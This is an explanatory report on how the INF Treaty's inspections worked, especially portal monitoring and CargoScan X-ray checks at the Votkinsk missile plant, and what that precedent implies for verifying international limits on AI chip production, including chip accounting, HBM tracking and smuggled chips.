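# INF Treaty inspections and Votkinsk portal monitoring as a model for verifying AI chips

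## What did the INF Treaty ban, and how did its inspections begin and end?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and banned them from having such missiles again. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it was in force from 1 June 1988 until August 2019. It interests people who want to verify limits on AI because such limits would probably require rival governments to check on each other's chip factories and data centres, which governments are reluctant to open to foreigners. Under the treaty, two hostile governments accepted something similar when each let the other keep inspectors at the gate of one of its missile plants for 13 years.

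### The missiles

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles whose range fell within set limits, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It covered ballistic missiles, which burn their rockets for a few minutes and then coast, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small pilotless aircraft. Missiles fired from ships and aircraft stayed legal, an exception that caused a good deal of trouble thirty years later. The treaty did not ban the nuclear warheads themselves. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a detailed account of how the two sides carried out the agreement, notes that crews removed the warheads before destroying the missiles and that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling them.

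The dispute began with the Soviet SS-20, a missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres and three warheads that could each hit a different target. It was carried on a truck, which made it hard to find. According to the history accompanying the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the SS-20 covered Western Europe and, from bases further east, most of Asia. NATO responded in December 1979 with a double decision to offer talks and, if they failed, to station 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe.

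The Pershing IIs went to West Germany, a short flight from important Soviet targets. Soviet leaders with only minutes of warning might fire back before they knew what was happening, and Soviet commanders disliked these missiles enough to support a treaty that required their own side to destroy far more weapons. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the American missiles began to arrive, and didn't return until March 1985.

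### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

According to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter from the official history of the US inspection agency, American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspection, meaning checks made in person at the other side's facilities, for more than 30 years. They had achieved little. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 let small teams of officers observe large military exercises in Europe, but only five such inspections took place in 1987. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet side went further and accepted intrusive inspection in principle.

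That promise was worth little while Moscow refused to sign a missile deal without parallel deals on long-range weapons and missile defence. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified papers from both governments, shows how this changed. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, wrote a long memorandum in favour of "untying the package", or separating the missile deal from the other two. His reasons were mostly about American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought only a major Soviet initiative would secure an agreement in the president's two remaining years in office. The Politburo decided to separate the deals the next day.

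In March the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place" and, to their surprise, the Soviets accepted. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow in April, Gorbachev offered him a more thorough regime than Washington was prepared for. Gorbachev also gave up the new SS-23, which the Soviet side said could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the ban. That concession eliminated 239 modern missiles and angered many in the Soviet military.

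The treaty as signed is much narrower than "any time and place", since inspectors could go only to sites on an agreed list. Soviet reluctance was probably not the main reason, if the Archive is right that Moscow was willing to go further than the American position. In *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), one participant recalls that each time the American planners closed a loophole, members of their own team found another way around. Planning stalled because nobody was willing to say "this is as good as we can get".

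The Americans eventually defended a limited standard for verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of seeing some sign of any militarily meaningful Soviet deployment. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, find that the treaties of the period shared this standard, which was to detect any violation large enough to matter in time to respond. They also report that most experts think US–Soviet relations improved first and the treaties followed, which would mean that inspections became possible because relations had already improved.

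### Five kinds of inspection

Inspections started from a register that each side gave the other, listing its banned missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, with their locations, dimensions and photographs. The two governments updated these registers every six months and reported each missile movement within 48 hours of its completion. Until they were destroyed, banned missiles could be only at listed sites or in transit for up to 25 days. An SS-20 found anywhere else was therefore a violation, without any need to prove what the Soviet Union intended to do with it.

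Article XI of the treaty gave each side the right to check the register through on-site inspections. The baseline inspections came first, between 1 July and 29 August 1988. Teams of ten visited some 160 bases, depots and other facilities in the Soviet Union, the United States and seven allied countries, counted what was there, and compared it with the declared numbers. Richter judges that the results generally confirmed the declarations. This mattered because a false register would have made every later check worthless.

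During elimination inspections, teams of up to 20 watched the other side crush, burn, explode or cut up its weapons. Each government could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them unarmed, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s this way. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The other side could also carry out a closeout inspection within 60 days of a base or depot's scheduled closure to confirm that the missiles were gone and the work had stopped.

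The short-notice inspections came closest to the original slogan. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. The inspecting government gave at least 16 hours' notice of its team's arrival in the country, but the team named the site only after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop banned items from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Once inside, the team had 24 hours to inspect any building, vehicle or container big enough to hide a banned item.

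After 1991, inspectors made these visits to confirm that closed sites stayed closed. Some sites needed a closer look because the Soviet Union had moved its SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile, into several former SS-20 bases, and the two missiles looked alike from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart partly by radiation, since the SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 three.

The fifth kind was portal monitoring, in which up to 30 resident inspectors continuously watched a plant's exits and perimeter but never entered it. The Americans lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviets lived outside Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

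Besides inspections, each side used national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own remote tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Article XII barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding banned activity from them. For up to three years, it also let each side ask, six times a year, to see the missiles at one of the other's bases for long-range mobile missiles. Within six hours, the other side had to open the shed roofs at that base and display the missiles in the open, where a satellite could see them.

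Inspectors could only record facts, and their governments decided whether those facts showed a violation. The treaty set up the Special Verification Commission, a forum in Geneva that either side could convene, to discuss disagreements. The commission had no judge and could not impose a decision, so a dispute ended only when both governments agreed to end it.

### The plants that inspectors could not enter

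Paragraphs 3, 4 and 5 of Article XI exempt missile production plants from the baseline, closeout and short-notice inspections. The summary in *INF Treaty*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), omits this exemption and lists production plants among the places open to inspection. Inspectors could visit factories that made launchers, but portal monitoring was the only direct check on plants that made the missiles, and it applied to one plant on each side.

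Monitoring one plant was nearly enough to cover Soviet production of the banned missiles. The treaty's data annex names Votkinsk as the only production site for the SS-20, the SS-12 and the SS-23. It lists four American plants, of which Soviet inspectors monitored only Hercules. The others were a plant in Texas for the older Pershing IA and two in Florida and California for cruise missiles.

This lopsided arrangement came from a Soviet request to keep assembling the SS-25, a ballistic missile with a stage (a rocket section with its own motor) that closely resembled one in the SS-20. Article VI allowed this, and in return Article XI gave the other side the right to monitor the gates of any plant that assembled such a lookalike. The United States made no lookalike, so the negotiators picked a former Pershing plant to give Moscow a matching right. Both sides would have lost the right to monitor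 if neither had assembled a lookalike for 12 consecutive months after the second year, unless such assembly started again. Portal monitoring therefore addressed one known ambiguity at one known factory, and the treaty gave neither side a general right to monitor the other's missile industry.

### From expiry to collapse

All inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, and both gate posts ended their INF work that day. The ban itself had no end date, but from then on the two countries could check compliance only with their own satellites and intelligence services.

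American monitors nevertheless stayed at Votkinsk under START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons and had its own portal monitoring rules. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, dates the START monitoring there from January 1995. Russia kept no equivalent post in the United States, because its START right to monitor a missile plant in Utah had ended in April 2001, after American production there stopped. The monitoring at Votkinsk lasted until START I expired in December 2009.

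The dispute that ended the INF Treaty concerned a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American diplomats raised it with Moscow in 2013, and the State Department publicly declared Russia in violation in July 2014. Washington did not publicly explain the core of the charge until November 2018, when it said Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but it prohibited putting that missile on a mobile land launcher.

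Russia denied that the 9M729 had ever flown a prohibited distance and accused the United States of its own violations. The most serious accusation concerned American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, whose launchers resemble the naval ones that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia also objected to American target missiles and armed drones. Mizin (2018), in *Saving the INF Treaty*, thought a deliberate Russian breach unlikely and suspected brinkmanship over missile defence. Podvig and Woolf conclude that by all indications the American evidence was convincing. *The Moratorium That Was None*, a technical analysis of public information about the 9M729, also puts the missile's range well above 500 kilometres. The case against Russia looks strong, although the test data remain secret.

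The handling of the dispute made it harder to settle. The Special Verification Commission did not meet about it until late 2016, and the United States did not name the missile until late 2017. Mizin reports that at the December 2017 session the Americans gave a serial number and the date and place of a launch, and the Russians cited the exception for fixed launchers. According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States never gave Russia the proof that the two tested missiles were identical, although the dispute depended on whether they were.

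Podvig and Woolf compare the dispute over the 9M729 with an earlier one. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade it. Both governments broadly agreed on the facts, members of Congress visited the site, and Gorbachev, who wanted further treaties, agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar. In the 9M729 dispute, the two sides never agreed on the facts, and neither was especially attached to the INF Treaty. Vladimir Putin had complained about it for years, and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general.

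The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Russia said afterwards it would refrain from deploying missiles of the banned ranges. On 4 August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that moratorium.

### Could portal monitoring have caught the 9M729?

The treaty's monitoring right would not have covered a factory that made only cruise missiles, and it had lapsed twelve years before the Americans raised the issue. Article XI(6) covers plants that assemble ground-launched ballistic missiles with a stage resembling one from a banned missile or, failing that, an agreed plant that used to make banned ballistic missiles. The data annex does not name a production plant for the SSC-X-4, the one Soviet cruise missile that the treaty eliminated. It lists a factory in Sverdlovsk for that missile's launchers, and American inspectors visited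 it in July 1988 to confirm that the work had ended.

If the right had been wider and permanent, Americans at the gate of the correct factory could have measured the missiles coming out. A cruise missile's length is a good clue to how much fuel it holds and so how far it can fly. But measurements would not have shown whether a long-range cruise missile was legal, because the treaty allowed it on a ship and banned it on a truck, and the same missile can be used on either. Monitors at Votkinsk had an easier problem, since an SS-20 was banned wherever it went.

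The place to look was probably the launcher or the test range. Mizin suggested in 2018 that Russia could invite American inspectors to its range at Kapustin Yar. The treaty's original site list included a test range there, and until May 2001 the Americans could have inspected it at short notice without an invitation.

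## How did inspectors at Votkinsk check missiles without entering the factory?

The Americans at Votkinsk had to make sure that no SS-20 left a factory that was still shipping SS-25s. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's official history of the US inspection agency, explains why the two missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. SS-25s left the plant sealed in launch canisters, the tubes used to transport and fire them, and each canister sat inside a special railcar. The SS-25's first stage resembled the SS-20's, its canister was about the same size and weight, and its railcar looked like the ones that had carried SS-20s.

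The differences useful for telling an SS-20 from an SS-25 were inside the canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, a difference of 20 centimetres in a canister more than 19 metres long. The SS-25 figure covers only the cylindrical part of the stage. The SS-20 figure presumably does too, since the treaty's data annex gives the length of that whole stage as 4.60 metres.

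Inspectors could use the second stage to tell whether a missile was permitted because Article VI allowed a permitted missile only one stage that looked like a banned missile's. The SS-25's first stage already did, so its second stage had to look different.

In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, a memoir of his time as an American inspector at Votkinsk, Lifflander (2015) writes that missiles left the factory without their warheads, so the radiation check used at missile bases was no help at the gate.

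### Following a railcar through the gate

Section IX of the treaty's Inspection Protocol limited the ways out of the plant. The Soviet Union had to keep an agreed perimeter around the site and send anything that could hold an SS-20 through a single portal, with at most one railway line and one road. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency. The inspectors patrolled the perimeter, about 4.7 kilometres long, to check that the fence was intact and that nobody was moving objects over or through it.

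The protocol let inspectors weigh and measure every vehicle that came out, but in practice they used length alone. The two governments agreed on this in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which they signed in December 1989. It set the length threshold at 14 metres for railcars and the cargo sections of trucks.

At least 30 minutes before a vehicle of that size reached the portal, the Soviet side had to announce it and declare whether it held a missile as large and heavy as an SS-20. The vehicle then rolled out at no more than ten kilometres an hour, between rows of infrared lights and sensors that measured its dimensions.

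Inspectors had to let anything shorter than 14 metres through without looking inside. In theory, an SS-20's first stage, which was only 8.58 metres long, could have left in a shorter railcar for assembly elsewhere. The treaty's counting rules treated the SS-20 as a missile that moves in one piece, inside its canister. To exploit this gap, the Soviet government would have needed a second, secret assembly plant.

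If the Soviet side declared that a long railcar held no missile, the inspectors could look inside. They let it go if they saw nothing big enough to be or to contain an SS-20. If they found a large crate or a covered object, the Soviet side had to show that it was not a banned missile. The American inspectors couldn't pull off covers or open crates themselves, so without this rule they would have had no way to resolve a suspicion if the Soviets refused to open a crate.

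Inspectors examined a railcar much more closely if it was declared to hold a missile. The Soviet crew opened the car, and the inspectors climbed in to measure the canister's length and diameter. The crew closed the car and moved it to CargoScan, an American X-ray system built around a particle accelerator. The inspectors attached the car to a cable and pulled it slowly past the beam.

CargoScan could have revealed a good deal about the Soviet Union's best missile, so the memorandum restricted what it could image. The Americans could scan the cylindrical part of the second stage and a short margin at each end, 3.39 metres in all, which took about 20 seconds. Within that length, they could image only two strips, along the top and bottom of the missile, and not the 139-centimetre-wide band between them.

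The strips showed the points where the stage's straight casing began to curve, which gave its length. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the missiles would have been about 28 pixels wide.

The Soviet side could check for itself that the Americans stayed within these limits. Its staff marked on the railcar where the beam should go on and off, and they could put up shielding to protect the rest of the missile. They also fixed radiation detectors to the car, inside and outside the permitted zone, and the two sides read them together afterwards. If the image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it and start again. The Americans kept the images that complied, and both sides signed paper copies for a monthly report.

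Under one rule that favoured the factory, a missile could normally leave without a scan if CargoScan broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours. But the railcar had to wait if the Soviet side had caused the fault or if the fault was due to events outside anyone's control.

Finally, the Americans could have canisters opened eight times a year. The Soviet crew removed the front cover, and the inspectors looked in and measured the second stage without removing the missile. The inspectors chose which canisters to open, so the factory could not know in advance which missiles they would see.

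### Why eight canisters a year were not enough

Suppose that 80 missiles left the plant in a year and that the inspectors opened eight of them at random. The figure of 80 is an assumption, because the official history doesn't give the plant's actual output. It is not unreasonable, since three missile cars reached the gate in the first nine days of March 1990.

If one of the 80 was an SS-20 in disguise, the chance of finding it was 8 in 80, or 10%. With five hidden SS-20s, it is easier to work out the chance of missing them all. The first escapes if it is among the 72 canisters that stay shut, out of 80. The second must then be among the 71 other shut canisters, out of the remaining 79, and so on:

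(72 × 71 × 70 × 69 × 68) ÷ (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ≈ 0.58

The inspectors would therefore have had about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. The same method gives the other figures below.

| SS-20s hidden among 80 missiles | Chance that eight random openings find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 9 | 63% |
| 20 | 91% |

Many of the SS-20 bases in the treaty's register had nine missiles each. The Soviet Union could have smuggled out nine missiles in a year, enough for one such base, and still had a better than one in three chance of avoiding detection. If the plant had instead hidden one SS-20 every year for 13 years, the inspectors would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one.

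These odds might still have deterred cheating. An SS-20 found in an SS-25 canister would have been very hard to explain, and a government with a lot to lose might not accept even a 10% risk of exposure. But the United States wanted to know what was in every canister, and opening them all would have revealed far more of the SS-25 than the Soviet Union was willing to show. CargoScan could check every missile while showing very little of each. If the machine worked and the image was clear, inspectors could have found a single hidden SS-20 about as easily as twenty.

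The Americans arrived in July 1988 but did not start scanning missiles until the end of March 1990. Until then, they depended on outside measurements and the eight openings, so the table shows roughly the odds they faced.

### What it took to watch one gate

Colonel Douglas Englund led the first 24 Americans to Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. By September, a private company, Hughes Technical Services, supplied 23 of the 30 people permitted there, including engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists and cooks. A handful of military officers ran the post and dealt with the Soviet side. Everyone, including the nurse, took turns watching the traffic in 12-hour shifts, day and night, all year.

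The inspectors lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres next to the plant. They had to ask a day ahead to leave it. The Soviet side often refused, and when it agreed, escorts went with them. Relations still seem to have been friendly. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages between people who met at the post.

By June 1989 the inspectors had infrared sensors, cameras, traffic lights, barriers and wire loops in the ground that detected passing vehicles, all connected to a control room. Almost everything the Americans used came from abroad, and in January 1989 ten US Air Force cargo flights landed at the nearest large city. Trembley (1990), in the US Air Force thesis *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites*, concluded that future posts would also have to import nearly all their supplies, because the Soviet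 economy could not reliably provide even ordinary food of the quality Americans expected.

Trembley gives an official estimate of $12.4 million for the monitoring system, excluding development and testing. Installation, operation and supplies cost more than $10 million between June 1988 and July 1989. The United States therefore spent over $22 million to start monitoring one gate, before paying the Soviet Union for site preparation and transport. Trembley thought portal monitoring was perhaps the most expensive kind of inspection under the treaty.

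### The Soviet post in Utah

Twenty-one Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna on the same day. Hercules Plant No. 1 was a working factory of 185 acres, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left it each week, more than at Votkinsk. The inspectors observed everything that came out, through one portal and two other exits. They were looking for stages of the Pershing II, which the plant had stopped making in 1987. Their task was simpler than the one at Votkinsk because they did not have to distinguish these stages from those of a similar missile.

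The Soviet inspectors at the American plant had no X-ray system, and the memorandum barred them from installing one unless either side later gave notice to change the arrangement. In exchange, the Americans let them look directly at any missile stage above a set size and measure it with a tape or a rod. The threshold was at first 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. In December 1989 the two sides lowered the length to 3.25 metres. Trucks carrying nitroglycerin and other explosives could leave without stopping once the inspectors had been given the chance to measure each type of truck.

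Viewing every stage directly was simpler and cheaper than using an X-ray machine. Inspectors could do this at Magna because the United States was willing to show what the plant made, but the Soviet Union would not show the SS-25.

### The CargoScan dispute of 1990

CargoScan was late. In June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, Soviet engineers had not finished its buildings, and Soviet officials had not approved its technical documents and operating procedures. Lifflander recalls that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty pointed to the missing machine as proof that nobody could verify peace with Moscow.

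In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray system ready, but Soviet officials objected to how it stored data on magnetic tape, the procedures for operating it jointly and the safety rules for the X-rays. Lifflander adds that they worried about what a powerful beam might do to a missile full of solid fuel, and about which design details it might reveal. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered the objections one by one and argued that the treaty and the new memorandum already allowed him to use the machine.

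The text of the memorandum gave him a good case, since it described CargoScan's operation in detail and expressly allowed the Americans to store images permanently at the portal. But it left some matters to be settled after installation, including which detectors would monitor the edges of the beam and how to decide whether the machine had caused a poor image. The Soviets therefore had some grounds for their position, though it blocked a right that the treaty had granted almost two years earlier.

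On 1 March a railcar left the factory carrying a declared missile. The inspectors measured the canister and Peterson asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to park the car in a heated inspection building while their governments talked, and it stayed there for eight days under constant American watch. A column in The Washington Post claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. According to Lifflander, the guards had rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the group threw a football around.

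The factory also worried about fines from its customer, the Defence Ministry, for late deliveries. The Soviet side told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would like to contribute.

On the evening of 9 March, the plant's officials announced that the missile was leaving and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened, and the Soviet crew opened it. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which meant it was an SS-25. Two more missile cars left the same day after manual inspections but without scans.

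Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of work on the details, the experts agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum had allowed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning every missile. Lifflander writes that the US government called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which probably made it easier for both sides to move on.

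The eight annual openings let the Americans identify the first missile when the X-ray was unavailable, with no equipment more complicated than a flashlight.

### What the method depended on

The missiles' size made them much easier to check from outside the factory. An SS-20 in its canister was over 19 metres long and weighed almost 43 tonnes, so nobody could take one out in a van. Inspectors could ignore every vehicle under 14 metres and concentrate on the few longer ones. Few enough missiles left the factory that a team of 30 could examine each one, and a delay of a few hours did not stop the factory from working.

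The check also needed a difference that was easy to measure and hard to fake. The length of a rocket stage worked well because changing it would have meant redesigning the missile. The Soviet Union could also accept revealing it, because the Americans learned only the shape of a few metres of casing, while the rest of the SS-25 and everything inside the factory stayed secret.

Portal monitoring would not have found SS-20s made at a secret second plant. To detect such missiles, the Americans relied on satellites, short-notice inspections, and the difficulty of hiding the launchers and bases the missiles need.

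The inspectors still needed Soviet cooperation every day, both to leave the compound and to have railcars moved into position. The Soviet inspectors' post in Magna, Utah, helped secure that cooperation. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating their colleagues there, and the American commanders regularly flew to Utah on their trips home to check on that treatment.

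## Could AI chip production be monitored at the factory gate?

Inspectors at the gate of a chip plant could help, but they could not rely on size as the Americans did at Votkinsk. AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running AI models, are small enough for a person to carry several in a bag. Most proposals would also let factories keep making them, so inspectors would have to count the chips and follow them to approved data centres. This is closer to how inspectors keep track of uranium than to how they looked for SS-20s.

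### How companies make an AI chip

Manufacture begins in a fabrication plant, or fab, which uses light to print dozens of processors onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Separate factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into a finished chip. Tests before and after packaging remove defective parts, and server makers mount the working chips in computers. Servers built with NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, typically hold eight of them.

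Many companies assemble servers, but very few can do the earlier steps. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, where no other firm matches its scale or its yield (the share of chips that work). Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs making the newest AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

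AI chips are easier to monitor than missiles in one respect, which is that secret factories are less of a concern. Portal monitoring at Votkinsk could not have found a secret second missile plant, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret fab for leading AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. China's emerging chip industry depends less on foreign suppliers, though inspectors would presumably know where its main plants are.

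### Who has proposed it

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists portal monitoring among several possible measures at leading fabs. Monitors would look for undeclared chips leaving and undeclared chip-making machines entering. The list is meant to show that governments could keep reliable accounts of AI chips mainly with methods they have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials. Baker says it is not a policy suggestion.

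*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites START I as a precedent for continuous monitoring of data centres, and adds that chip plants could be monitored continuously too. For ordinary inspections of chip plants, it cites the agreements on chemical weapons and nuclear tests as precedents. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also includes chip plant inspections, which could check that a plant makes only authorised designs or stays below a production limit.

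The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to other countries. The two leading countries would form its first Executive Council, and either could block a decision.

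The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Some models trained in 2025 already exceeded that limit. Countries would also have to declare any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") and keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay outside these facilities because it would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

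Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip through fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly until it reached a declared facility. They would also monitor HBM production. Any plant where this was not possible would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty's portal monitoring as a precedent, but they leave the monitoring methods to an annex they have not written.

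They also cite the wrong part of the INF Inspection Protocol. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, Section VII covers baseline, closeout and short-notice inspections, which did not apply to missile production plants. The portal procedures are in Section IX. The error doesn't damage their argument, since the treaty did provide for portal monitoring.

### A lorry-load of chips at the Votkinsk gate

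At a chip packaging plant, a fence and single exit like those at Votkinsk would still help, and the plant could still declare each shipment in advance. But the Votkinsk rule that let anything shorter than 14 metres through unopened would be useless for chips. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, fill two servers and would fit in a small van. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a complete data centre for 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, which could have left Votkinsk without a search.

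Weighing vehicles would not help much either, because two servers add little to the weight of a loaded lorry. Inspectors would have to search every vehicle, and probably everyone leaving on foot. The Soviet inspectors in Utah also monitored a busy gate, but they were looking only for large rocket stages.

Inspectors who opened a box would need to identify what was inside. At Votkinsk, they could tell the missiles apart by the length of the second stage. Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to judge from outside, but they think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. This would work less well at the gate of a fab, because the processors it ships have no HBM attached yet.

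Inspectors who recognised an AI chip still could not tell whether the shipment was legal. Under the MIRI draft, the same chip is legal in a declared data centre but illegal in a large undeclared one. As in the 9M729 dispute, what matters is where the item ends up, which inspectors at the factory cannot see.

A complete ban on making AI chips would be easier to check at the gate, because any AI chip coming out would be a violation. Scher and colleagues mention such a ban as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Inspectors would still have to visit plants that kept making other chips, such as phone chips.

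### Counting chips instead of measuring them

The alternative is to keep accounts of chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Countries declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is, and IAEA inspectors check the figures. They also seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them. Each chip could have a serial number that is hard to copy. Inspectors could seal the crates at the factory, and other inspectors could check the seals and serial numbers when the crates reached the data centre.

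Inspectors would not need to check every chip to catch a large diversion. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, about 390 could do it in a month. Suppose a plant ships 10,000 chips and has swapped 390 of them for dummies. By checking 75 at random, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Spreading the 390 over several shipments would not help the plant, provided inspectors kept checking the same share of chips. But if the plant had swapped only 16 of the 10,000, inspectors would have to check about 1,700 for the same chance of finding one.

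It also works only for chips that the plant has declared. To find undeclared ones, inspectors could compare the plant's output with the materials it used. If a hypothetical fab processes 1,000 wafers, each with 60 processors, and reports that 70% of the processors work, inspectors would expect 42,000 working processors. If 75% actually work, the fab has 45,000 and can hide 3,000, nearly eight times the 390 in the example above.

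HBM would provide a second check, since hidden processors would need memory, and memory makers have their own delivery records. Inspectors could also ask to see the processors that failed testing. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats defective chips as working ones until someone has certified their destruction. If that rule covered every processor that failed a test, a plant could not hide good ones by reporting them as bad. Packaging plants would be the best place to compare the records, because processors and memory come together there.

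Baker would add instruments to the chip-making machines to record production, and Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Most of these checks require inspectors to enter the plant and read its records. The Americans at Votkinsk did neither, and the Soviet Union could tolerate them partly because they stayed outside.

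The IAEA's experience suggests that accounting works well at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. But the same system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. Missing chips would also be harder to recover than missing uranium, because uranium gives off radiation and enriching it scatters detectable particles. Scher and Thiergart warn that, from a distance, a lost AI chip would be difficult to distinguish from other computer equipment.

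### Chips that have already left the factory

By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed all their declared INF missiles, so the monitors at Votkinsk only had to watch for new ones. An AI agreement would begin with millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

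Some of those chips are probably in China, despite American export restrictions that began in 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview about export controls, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips there in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain, because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes investigators have uncovered. Inspectors at the factory gate would not see this smuggling, because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and someone can divert it at each sale.

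Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, so it would remain even if new chips soon outnumbered the old ones. Their draft gives countries 120 days to locate their large clusters and bring them into declared facilities, while intelligence agencies look for any that remain hidden. A hidden stock would also gradually lose its value if nobody could add to it, since AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years.

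Location checks might help with chips already abroad. Tavenner describes a method that estimates a chip's position from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. But Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install the software such methods need, and those with something to hide would have a strong reason to decline.

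### Plants in Taiwan and other third countries

Votkinsk and Magna were in the two countries that signed the INF Treaty. The United States and China could not in the same way promise access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan or HBM plants in South Korea.

The INF Treaty faced a version of this problem, because many of the missiles were in allied countries. Richter explains that inspections there required the hosts' consent. In December 1987 the United States signed an agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain to allow the inspections, and the Soviet Union obtained the consent of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet inspectors could then fly into Frankfurt or the British airbase at Greenham Common, which is a good precedent for letting a rival's inspectors into a third country.

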